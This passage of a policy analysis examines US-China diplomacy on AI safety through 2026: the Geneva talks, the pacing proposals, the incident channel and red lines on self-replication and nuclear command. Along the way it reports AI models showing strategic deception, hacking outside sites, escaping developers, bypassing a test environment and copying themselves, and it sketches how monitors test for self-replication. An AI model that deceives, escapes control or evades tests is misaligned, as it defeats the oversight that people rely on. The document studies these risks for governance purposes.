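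China has more to contribute than these figures suggest. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution, evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk and found signs that several would engage in strategic deception, which bears on loss of control. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his own company's. Chinese regulators also have experience registering and testing models, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from it without copying the censorship.

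### Why they reject a bargain

The obvious trade would be for Washington to ease chip export controls in exchange for Beijing's promise of stronger safety measures. Singer would reject it, as Washington did in 2024. Sheehan objects that AI safety is an unsolved and changing problem, so progress takes sustained effort from people who want to solve it. He argues that a government that works on it as a half-hearted concession will do it badly, and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only a bargain.

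MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to test its models whether or not the other does, so that neither can treat its own safety work as a favour it might withdraw. Their example is the declaration of November 2024 in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already considered this wise, so the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce the policy. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants technical exchanges to lead to agreements that constrain Chinese AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander disagree because they think that would turn the exchanges into negotiations.

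Export controls can affect the talks even when they are off the agenda. Triolo, quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, argued that technical dialogue on safety will become harder if Washington publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. His argument is a serious objection to expecting Chinese engineers to speak freely while American officials tighten the controls.

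### The Geneva talks of 2024

The two governments had already tried something similar on 14 May 2024, when they met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI. An American official said beforehand that the purpose was to exchange views on technical risks, not to produce "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. None came out of the meeting, where the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China's account of the meeting, quoted by RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, described the Chinese stance on the restrictions as "stern".

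Knight and Singer blame a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts from inside the government, while Beijing sent diplomats who were more involved in foreign policy and chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and want both countries to send senior officials and specialists next time. Singer, writing alone a month after his article with Knight, added that the Chinese delegates wanted to get export controls lifted. If Singer is right, Beijing's choice of delegates reflected that goal, and adding engineers would not have changed it.

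The list of delegates does not clearly support either reading. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), China's delegation included the science ministry, the industry ministry and the CAC as well as foreign policy officials. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so Chinese officials had good reason to raise them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the foreign ministry's North American department led the talks for China, with support from the technical agencies. On this view, Beijing saw AI partly as a way to help steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done.

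We can't tell from a list of ministries how much any delegate knew about AI, so the mismatch may have been real. Beijing did object to export controls, but that doesn't prove it came for nothing else, since the Americans brought a grievance too. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser at the time, judged the meeting less harshly. He wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it had no significant results but that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

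The Geneva talks fit poorly with the premise that Beijing worries more than Washington about loss of control, because Washington wanted to discuss extreme risks while Beijing wanted to discuss trade. When Singer wrote in 2026 that recognition of such risks was "no longer one-sided", he implied that the Americans had previously been the more worried side.

### Whether both sides want to discuss loss of control

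*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a systematic comparison of documents from the same period, gives a similar picture. The team collected 44 policy and corporate documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line in the original and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or governance method it discussed, which produced 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then separately judged whether the countries' views on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

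American and Chinese documents overlapped strongly on the risks from unreliable AI systems and from systems that give users too little information about how they work. Loss of control fell under "dangerous capabilities", together with weapons, cyberattacks and mass persuasion, and the overlap for that category as a whole was moderate. Within it, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, but American documents discussed these problems far more. The two countries were closer on chemical and biological weapons, though a Chinese standards committee dropped its reference to such weapons from a later draft of a safety standard.

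This is evidence against the premise as of early 2024, and it comes from a study meant to find common ground. But the evidence is now dated. Much of the American material came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded, and the Chinese documents predate the September 2024 framework, which includes a scenario of AI seizing power. If Beijing has worried more than Washington at any point, that probably began after these documents were written, and it may be due as much to a new president in Washington as to new thinking in Beijing.

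The April 2026 visit by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren tested whether Chinese experts would discuss loss of control when it was the main subject. Over six days the three Americans spoke at two public forums and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. Mark Beall, former director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren, a China researcher, explained how people might oversee systems too complex to supervise unaided, using several layers of monitoring, research into what happens inside a model, and other AI systems as overseers. Steven Kelly presented his institute's method, adapted from intelligence work, for listing early signs of loss of control so that governments can spot it before it becomes a crisis.

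Kelly and colleagues concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue and that making common cause on the risk was not a concession. They name no Chinese participant and report no Chinese reply about loss of control, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust. Beall gave more detail in a Townhall column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He wrote that every Chinese counterpart complained about American policy, always starting with export controls, and then asked to move the conversation "from competition to managed risk". Beall believed that many of the officials understood the shared threat, but someone who mainly wanted the controls lifted would have said the same things in the same order. The trip showed that well-connected Chinese people will listen to Americans on loss of control, but not how much the subject worries them.

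Chinese experts have also argued for exchanges. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 rounds of Track II dialogue that Tsinghua University's security centre and Brookings have held since October 2019. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, reports that unofficial talks between the two countries already cover loss of control, and recommends joint discussions on how to evaluate models. A Tsinghua expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow technical exchanges, a view close to Sheehan's.

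A small survey suggests that people who join such dialogues tend to believe in them. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people from Track II talks and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave better than even odds of productive talks to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly everything. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk, but not loss of control. Thirteen people from one diplomat's network are weak evidence, but the result fits the Brookings agenda, which also starts with dangers that come from people.

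Kimmel also reports a hawkish objection that Beijing may want to talk without acting. Talks make a government look responsible and can delay binding rules. Political disputes can also halt them, as when China suspended several dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel accepts much of this but still thinks the talks are worthwhile, because the Americans would give up little in a parallel exchange. Wasted time would be a tolerable loss, and a smaller one than a leak of valuable technical knowledge.

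### Sharing safety research with a rival

America could also share its research on alignment and control without waiting for China to do the same. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which mainly concerns slowing AI development, proposes that both countries publish such research but sees a case for American publication even if China keeps its own work secret. An uncontrollable Chinese model would endanger Americans too, so America gains more from sharing a method that prevents one than from keeping it secret. Chinese developers might also build the method into open-weight models that people around the world use. The think tank still wants American companies to guard the rest of their technology.

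In a Cold War precedent for such exchanges, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These locks stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

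AI safety methods are harder to separate from the thing they make safe. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can teach it Communist Party ideology as easily as American values.
- A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can double as training material for cyberattacks.
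- Research into how models work internally, which people pursue largely for safety's sake, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These help developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are.

Sheehan would probably want even America's adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure those percentages in advance, and research that looks harmless today may improve capabilities later.

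His test also leaves out how people behave once they have a safer system. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. American officials worried that nuclear locks would have a similar effect in Pakistan, which might keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control over them. Suppose a Chinese model has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster that reaches America, and a shared technique cuts this to 3 percent. If Chinese operators then trust the model enough to put it in twice as many critical systems, and the risk grows in proportion, the chance of disaster rises to 6 percent. In this case, the technique makes Americans safer only if use of the model grows by less than a third.

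Secrecy is not necessarily better. Operators may put the model into those systems anyway, in which case the locks only help. Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques themselves, as RAND concedes, although it thinks even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. Much of the knowledge is already public. Bucknall and colleagues found that China became American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers in 2017 and had remained so.

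The reasonable course is to choose exchanges by subject. Bucknall and colleagues judged each area of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They thought verification methods and shared protocols might be the most suitable. RAND prefers nontechnical subjects such as incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required in some form. Publishing ways to monitor and contain AI agents seems better than publishing research on how models work inside, since it reveals less about how to build a stronger model. But it would not protect against the seatbelt effect, because people will use an agent more if they can contain it.

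### What the exchanges require of Beijing

Technical exchanges require only the first of the four steps, some belief that the risk is real. Somebody with authority in Beijing must take the danger seriously enough to send specialists and let them speak. Beijing does not have to rank the danger above falling behind, because exchanges do not require it to slow down or to accept and keep any limits. One-sided publication does not require China's leaders to believe in the risk at all. It works if Chinese developers read the research and use it, and any company has commercial reasons to want a model that follows instructions.

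## The proposal to discuss slowing frontier AI, and the official talks of 2026

Technical exchanges do not address the speed of AI development. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, urged the Trump administration to discuss it with Beijing at official talks later that month. The think tank asked only for a discussion, did not expect a treaty, and accepted that neither government had to agree to a pause. It wanted both governments to have real options if human control over AI began to fail.

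The report starts from the claim that work on controlling AI lacks time more than it lacks chips, energy or money. Competition makes the shortage worse, since American laboratories race one another as well as the Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after disclosing in July that internal models had hacked outside sites, but both largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. The employees' open letter called for pacing but did not define how it would work. People who could design a mechanism may not start until one of the two governments treats pacing as at least possible, so the think tank valued the talks partly as a signal to those people.

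### Five results to aim for

The Center for American Progress wanted the Americans to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face intrusion and let the Chinese ask questions. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology research centre at Georgetown University, who thinks that honestly showing what Americans observe, and what they do about it, is a powerful way to influence China. The Americans would then ask outright whether China was open to developing ways to pace AI. If it was, the talks could aim for five results:

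1. An "AI red phone", a channel for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, meaning one that would require steps to slow development.
3. A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public, with both countries committing to publish their latest work.
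5. A joint statement in which Trump and Xi would affirm their concern about loss of control and commit to dialogue on possible pacing.

Pacing depends on how the two governments define a genuine threat, because the definition would act as a trigger. Suppose they agreed that a model counts as one if it copies itself to outside servers and resists removal. Neither would have to slow down now, but if such a model appeared, they would already agree that it mattered. The think tank would start with a narrow definition and widen it over time.

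Such a trigger only works if there is time to act between the warning and the disaster, and the sudden leap described in China's 2025 safety framework might not allow that. Agreeing on definitions could also be difficult. The report cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that Chinese writers define loss of control in many ways, and it concedes that a government can always find a reason to reject a definition.

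The working group would compare how each country already uses testing and restrictions on models. It could include scientists, companies and independent safety groups as well as officials. It would also explore a Chinese suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could do serious harm. The report does not say whether a slower pace would mean a cap on computing power, a delay before release or something else. That is defensible in a proposal for a first conversation, but it means the two sides could agree to discuss pacing with quite different things in mind.

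### Why the Party might want to talk

The Center for American Progress does not ask Washington to trust Beijing. It argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to engage:

1. The Party's core interest is to keep its power and legitimacy.
2. A rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule.
3. The Party probably thinks such an AI is more likely to come from an American laboratory, rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, than from a Chinese laboratory that it believes it has under control.
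4. Beijing should therefore be keen to know how Washington intends to reduce the risk.

The claim about the Party's core interest is hard to dispute, and the think tank cites the Party's treatment of Tibetans, Uyghurs and demonstrators in Hong Kong as evidence. The claim about chaos resembles the warning that Musk said he gave Chinese leaders in 2023. The usual reply is that Beijing could shut the system down and detain those responsible. That is a strong objection to Musk's version, which concerns a system in a Chinese data centre, but not to the think tank's, because the Party can't switch off an American model or arrest the people who built it.

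The claim that the Party fears American laboratories more than its own has the weakest support. The report says that the Party "likely perceives" the risk this way and cites a speech by Xi as a sign of this. But the quoted passage calls for keeping AI under human control and does not single out American laboratories. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes Chinese officials as increasingly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos, but they feared that somebody would use it as a weapon against China. A model that obeyed American orders perfectly would be more useful for that purpose than one that escaped. Better American control over AI would therefore not calm this fear and might make it worse.

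The Party's confidence in its own laboratories may also be misplaced, since Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment in August. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about what the Party believes. But a government that thinks the danger comes from abroad has little reason to look for it in its own laboratories.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is only that Beijing should want information about American safeguards. Someone who fears only American laboratories would want only American laboratories to slow down. As an invented example, suppose Beijing puts the total danger at 10 units, of which 8 come from American laboratories and 2 from Chinese ones, and a slowdown halves the danger from any country that adopts it. Suppose too that slowing its own developers would cost Beijing the equivalent of 3 units in lost ground. Beijing would value the possible outcomes as follows:

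| Who slows down | Danger removed | Cost to Beijing | Net value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both countries | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither country | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only China | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Beijing's fear of American laboratories makes it likely to begin by demanding that the Americans slow down alone. If Washington refused, Beijing could drop that demand, because it would still prefer a joint slowdown to none as long as the harm from losing ground was less than 5. That harm might be smaller than if China slowed alone, because its rival would be slowing too, or larger if a joint slowdown fixed China in second place.

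### Two conditions from Chinese state television

Chinese state media published a demand for American restraint before the talks began. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, posted a long attack titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", asking how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had become a byword for surveillance and hegemony. Bloomberg noted that the account often signals official thinking, so the post is more informative than an ordinary newspaper column, though it isn't a statement of government policy.

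Yuyuan Tantian set two conditions for substantive talks. The participants would have to jointly draw a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", and the United States would first have to prove that its rules work equally well against its own companies.

The Center for American Progress welcomed the demand for a line between security threats and competition, and borrowed the phrase "genuine security threat" from it. The think tank does not discuss how the Chinese side would surely want to use that line to classify American chip controls as competition. Tsinghua CISS lists other measures that the two governments have taken or considered on security grounds. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters, and American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese AI models. China's national vulnerability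 database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

To separate security from commerce, each government would have to admit that some of its security measures were really commercial, and that argument could easily take up the whole meeting. The narrow definition the think tank recommends would avoid much of the argument, since delegates could agree that a self-copying model is a threat without settling whether a power inverter is one.

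The think tank describes the second condition, about American companies, as "mostly already achieved". The post asked Washington to investigate its own companies, to publish the purposes, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and to subject them to third-party audits. With the general demand that rules bind Americans, there are four things to check.

American rules bind American companies. The Trump administration runs what the think tank calls a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. It applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. This is the report's best evidence, and it undercuts the Chinese complaint that Washington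 wants rules only for others.

There is much less evidence on the other three demands. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and some members of Congress want hearings, but the report doesn't establish whether the federal government is investigating. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models, but not until January 2028, and it covers only one state. The government's licensing rules remain unpublished, though the think tank has demanded their release and predicts that the secrecy is "likely unsustainable".

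Publishing those rules might not satisfy Beijing. The "identification mechanisms" in the post appear to be the tools Anthropic uses to detect users in China, which are separate from the American licensing system. Yuyuan Tantian complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send a user's location and identity markers to remote servers without consent. Beijing may also see export controls on Mythos as another way to deny China the best models, since its officials already question why Anthropic denies them access.

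Washington has therefore met one of the four demands. State governments have started on investigations and audits, but nobody has met the demand for publication. "Mostly already achieved" is too generous, although an American delegate could still usefully raise the point about licensing.

### From the May summit to the September talks

Trump and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the agreement on 19 May. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to put them in place while the two countries were competing, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs.

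Treasury Secretary Bessent, who later led the American side, described a narrower purpose to CNBC. He said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he also doubted there would be talks if China were ahead. He said Washington would put American best practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world". The complaint in August that America was turning its own safety boundaries into "the default rules for the entire world" reads like a reply to him.

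An agenda about non-state actors suits two governments that distrust each other, because terrorists threaten both and neither government has to restrain itself. But such an agenda covers only misuse and leaves out the risk that a model escapes from its own developer.

By September the American agenda had moved somewhat closer to addressing loss of control. According to the Center for American Progress, Reuters reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had floated a proposal for American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information. Such monitoring could also catch escaped agents, since a company under attack may find them hard to distinguish from agents following orders. The think tank thought self-policing was inadequate after the summer's incidents. This is a fair objection, since the laboratories policing themselves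 would include those whose models had escaped.

Bessent had also rejected a slowdown before the talks began. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank thought this could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change his mind or that nothing would. Asking the Chinese delegation about pacing would have helped show which was right, because Bessent's stated reason depends on their answer.

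Chinese officials were guarded about the talks. In July they were still asking what the agenda would be, partly to decide whom to send, Bloomberg reported. On 7 September Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, would not confirm that talks were coming, saying only that the two sides were in communication about AI. A week later the ministry objected to Amodei's essay, which combined a global slowdown with curbs on China's AI, the Associated Press reported in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Chinese commentators were meanwhile claiming that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times. Anyone who believed this would have taken an American proposal to slow down as confirmation of that fear.

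Chinese and US officials finally discussed AI on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, during consultations on economic and trade issues. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". Thorbecke had wanted to keep AI separate from trade. In a column carried by Jewish World Review, she set a modest measure of success, which was that each side should learn enough about what the other feared, and what it was doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. The public accounts are too brief to show whether the meeting achieved that.

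Xi visited the White House on 24 September. Before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Xi asked for human control of AI while Trump resisted curbs, which supports the premise that Beijing worries more. But Xi was repeating a principle he had already stated in July, and he named no limit that China would accept. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump's treasury secretary, Bessent, had spent the weekend's talks working on a channel for AI incidents. This channel was the most practical safety measure to come out of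 the summit.

### What the two governments agreed

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is to take place by November. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the dialogue is not restricted to systems that far exceed human ability. The Chinese government's text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which otherwise match closely.

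Neither announcement explained what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. For example, if an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, a call from Washington would help only if Beijing believed that nobody had sent the agent. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and those would matter if such a call failed to persuade Beijing.

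In October the Chinese state television account set out how it thought the talks should continue. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* quotes a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. It lists three subjects:

- The two sides would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control.
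- They would settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report them.
- They would place AI governance within wider exchanges between the countries, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for other nations.

This list is some evidence against the suspicion that Beijing wants restraint only from Americans. A duty to report escaped models would bind China too, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted some consequence for breaking it. The article is also more optimistic than the August post, and says that both sides are willing to cooperate. It reports advice from the California state senator Jerry McNerney that his state could act first while the federal government was slow. But reporting an escape is a much smaller concession than slowing development, which the article does not propose.

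Describing the American plans on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the technical exchange that Sheehan and the Brookings writers wanted. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

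It is uncertain whether the exchange due by November took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October about the date and the level of the officials, Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible Chinese department. By 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date, EconoTimes reported. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The governments may have treated that meeting as the exchange, held a separate one without publicity, or missed their deadline.

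The think tank's five proposals can be compared with what was public by early December.

| Proposed result | What the governments did |
|---|---|
| AI red phone | Agreed to a channel for AI incidents, without publishing thresholds, staffing or duties |
| Definition of a genuine security threat | Announced none; Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to take up risk grading |
| Working group on pacing | Set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with no public mandate to discuss pacing |
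| Declaration on publishing safety research | Announced none; Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices, which need not be public |
| Presidents' joint statement on loss of control and pacing | Published separate texts in September on the dialogue and the channel, with no commitment to discuss pacing |

Washington and Beijing adopted the outline of the red phone and part of the working group. They left out pacing, which distinguished the proposal from a technical exchange. The think tank deserves little credit for the red phone, because Bessent was working on the channel within days of its report and had probably planned to before he could have read it.

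### What a superficial agreement could still do

Even a superficial agreement on pacing could be useful. Two governments that distrust each other might sign a statement about human control and change nothing in their laboratories, but the statement could still make a slowdown easier to propose in both countries. Opponents in Washington could no longer tell an American official who proposed one that the Chinese refuse to discuss it, and a Chinese adviser who shared the official's worry could cite Xi's signature when colleagues called pacing an American trick. Companies and researchers would have a reason to work out mechanisms that they now regard as hypothetical. The Center for American Progress relies on much the same reasoning when it asks for a presidential statement as a message to people around the world.

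A superficial agreement can also make further action politically harder, because it lets leaders say they have dealt with the problem. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the text commits them to do next. If a statement names pacing and sets a date for a working group, somebody has to report progress on that date. The September announcement set a deadline but did not mention pacing, so officials could meet it, or quietly miss it, without discussing a slowdown.

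If both governments turned the proposal down, the think tank would want other countries, companies and civil society to keep the discussion going until conditions improved, as climate campaigners have done when major powers lost interest. These groups could do that without Beijing or Washington, but they couldn't bring about a slowdown on their own.

The proposal requires both governments to take the first of the four steps, because officials who don't believe in loss of control have no reason to define it or set up a working group on it. It also requires a conditional form of the second. Leaders don't have to rank the risk above falling behind today, but they must accept that some future event would make them do so, or defining a genuine threat would lead to no action. The commitment to publish safety research requires a little of the third step, because governments would have to get their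 own developers to cooperate. Actual pacing would require all four. Both governments must worry enough to discuss a slowdown, but Beijing doesn't have to worry more than Washington. In September 2026, neither government publicly said it was ready for that discussion.

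## Joint red lines, from nuclear weapons to autonomous AI

A government can accept a red line without slowing AI development, because its developers may build models as fast as they like provided that no model does one specified thing. This appeals to people who think pacing is out of reach, but it also makes red lines easy to fake, since two governments can forbid something that neither would do or that nobody could detect.

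### What makes a red line usable

A usable red line needs a definition of the prohibited behaviour precise enough for both sides to recognise it, a test for violations, and a response agreed beforehand. Each of these takes a lot of work, as with the common proposal that no AI may copy itself without permission.

"Copying" covers a lot of innocent activity. Cloud companies automatically start extra copies of a popular model when demand rises, and engineers routinely back models up. A workable definition might cover only cases where an AI system starts, or tries to start, a working copy of itself on a computer that its operator has not approved for the purpose. That would leave out an AI that trains a different but equally capable system, so the drafters would need another clause.

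To test whether a model would copy itself without permission, researchers could put it in a sealed network with access to its own parameters, a second server it isn't allowed to use, and a long task that would go faster with a copy's help. They would run the test many times without mentioning copying and count the attempts. Finding no attempts would not rule out the behaviour. If a model tries to copy itself once in every 10,000 runs, 300 test runs have only about a 3 percent chance of catching it, while a million runs by customers would produce about 100 attempts. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested. Developers would therefore also need to monitor the model after release, for example with an alarm that goes off when anything moves files as large as its parameters.

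Whether an AI model counts as capable of self-replication can depend on the test. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), gave two open-weight models the tools to operate a computer and told them to replicate. One succeeded in 50 percent of trials and the other in 90 percent, but the machine already held their parameters. *RepliBench* (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, set a harder problem. It divides an escape into obtaining money and computing power, getting the parameters out, installing the copy and keeping it running. The best model of the time managed many of these tasks but had trouble with the identity checks that cloud providers use. Both results are old now, and both measured whether a model can copy itself when told to, not whether it does so unasked. If two governments banned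 "self-replication" without specifying a test, each could pick one that its own models pass.

A red line needs an agreed response. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that its model has started a copy of itself on a rented server in Singapore. The two governments might have agreed that the laboratory must suspend the model until it finds the cause, and that Beijing must warn Washington within a day through the new incident channel. They would also need a penalty for a laboratory that fails to report an incident, since otherwise the other side could only complain. For open-weight models, the red line would have to apply before release, because investigators could hardly tell afterwards which copies a human had started.

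### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The American and Chinese presidents have jointly stated only one red line on AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

That sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser. He describes the Chinese as inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it would open a visible gap between Beijing and Moscow. This account is compatible with MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the diplomats were negotiating only the announcement. But if it took that long to announce a policy that neither side meant to change, a harder agreement would probably take even longer.

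The statement covers the decision to launch but nothing that leads up to it. An AI warning system might report to an officer that missiles will land in twelve minutes, while an AI planning system supplies a list of targets. If he approves the list, a human has made the decision, but based entirely on information from software. Biden and Xi did not define human control, so they left open whether this would count.

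The two governments also left the commitment unverified, so a violation might not be discovered until a war. To check compliance, inspectors would have to see the software and procedures of the other side's nuclear command, which are among each state's most closely guarded secrets. Sullivan notes that inspectors can count missiles and warheads because they have detectable signatures, while counting algorithms is "quite another" matter.

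The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, includes Xi's agreement in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The agreement suggests that Beijing will sign something about AI with Washington, but it is weak evidence that Beijing worries more than Washington about losing control of AI. Biden agreed to the same words, and a leader who would never let a general launch nuclear weapons without him has every reason to refuse a machine that power, whether or not he thinks AI could escape human control.

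### Proposals to extend it

In May 2026, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, proposed extending the statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and taking its principle to the United Nations. He also proposed adding detailed working rules for assessing and controlling the risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so he thinks the two sides have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised his proposals in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

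Sun's working rules would supply the definition that Biden and Xi left out. One rule might let AI sort satellite images but require two people to examine the raw data before anyone treats an alert as real. Neither side could inspect the other's bunkers to check compliance. Each might still learn something from the joint or parallel exercises that Sun's colleague Xiao Qian suggests for AI-related risks, because it is usually noticeable when officers have never practised a procedure.

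Wider membership matters mainly because of Russia, since Britain and France had made a similar pledge with the United States in 2022. Trump, Xi and Putin had an obvious opportunity to include Russia on 19 November 2026, when they met in Shenzhen and issued a "peace declaration". They reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), which adds that Putin said the text would not force countries to comply. AI is not among the points of agreement that Croucher (2026) picks out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, which are UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the old vow about nuclear war.

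China's usual reason for avoiding nuclear agreements does not explain the omission. Beijing has little motive to accept limits while it holds more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia each hold more than 5,000, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out. But a rule about who decides to launch would not limit the size of China's arsenal. Moscow may still object to the language, or perhaps nobody raised it. Sun's plan for more members has made no visible progress.

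Paul Triolo wants red lines on more subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" through which the two governments would agree on red lines for hacking with AI, biological threats, military systems that escalate a conflict on their own, model theft, and the use of AI by third parties such as terrorists. Tying the lines to crisis management is sensible because it makes officials think about the response as well as the ban. However, the subjects differ greatly in difficulty.

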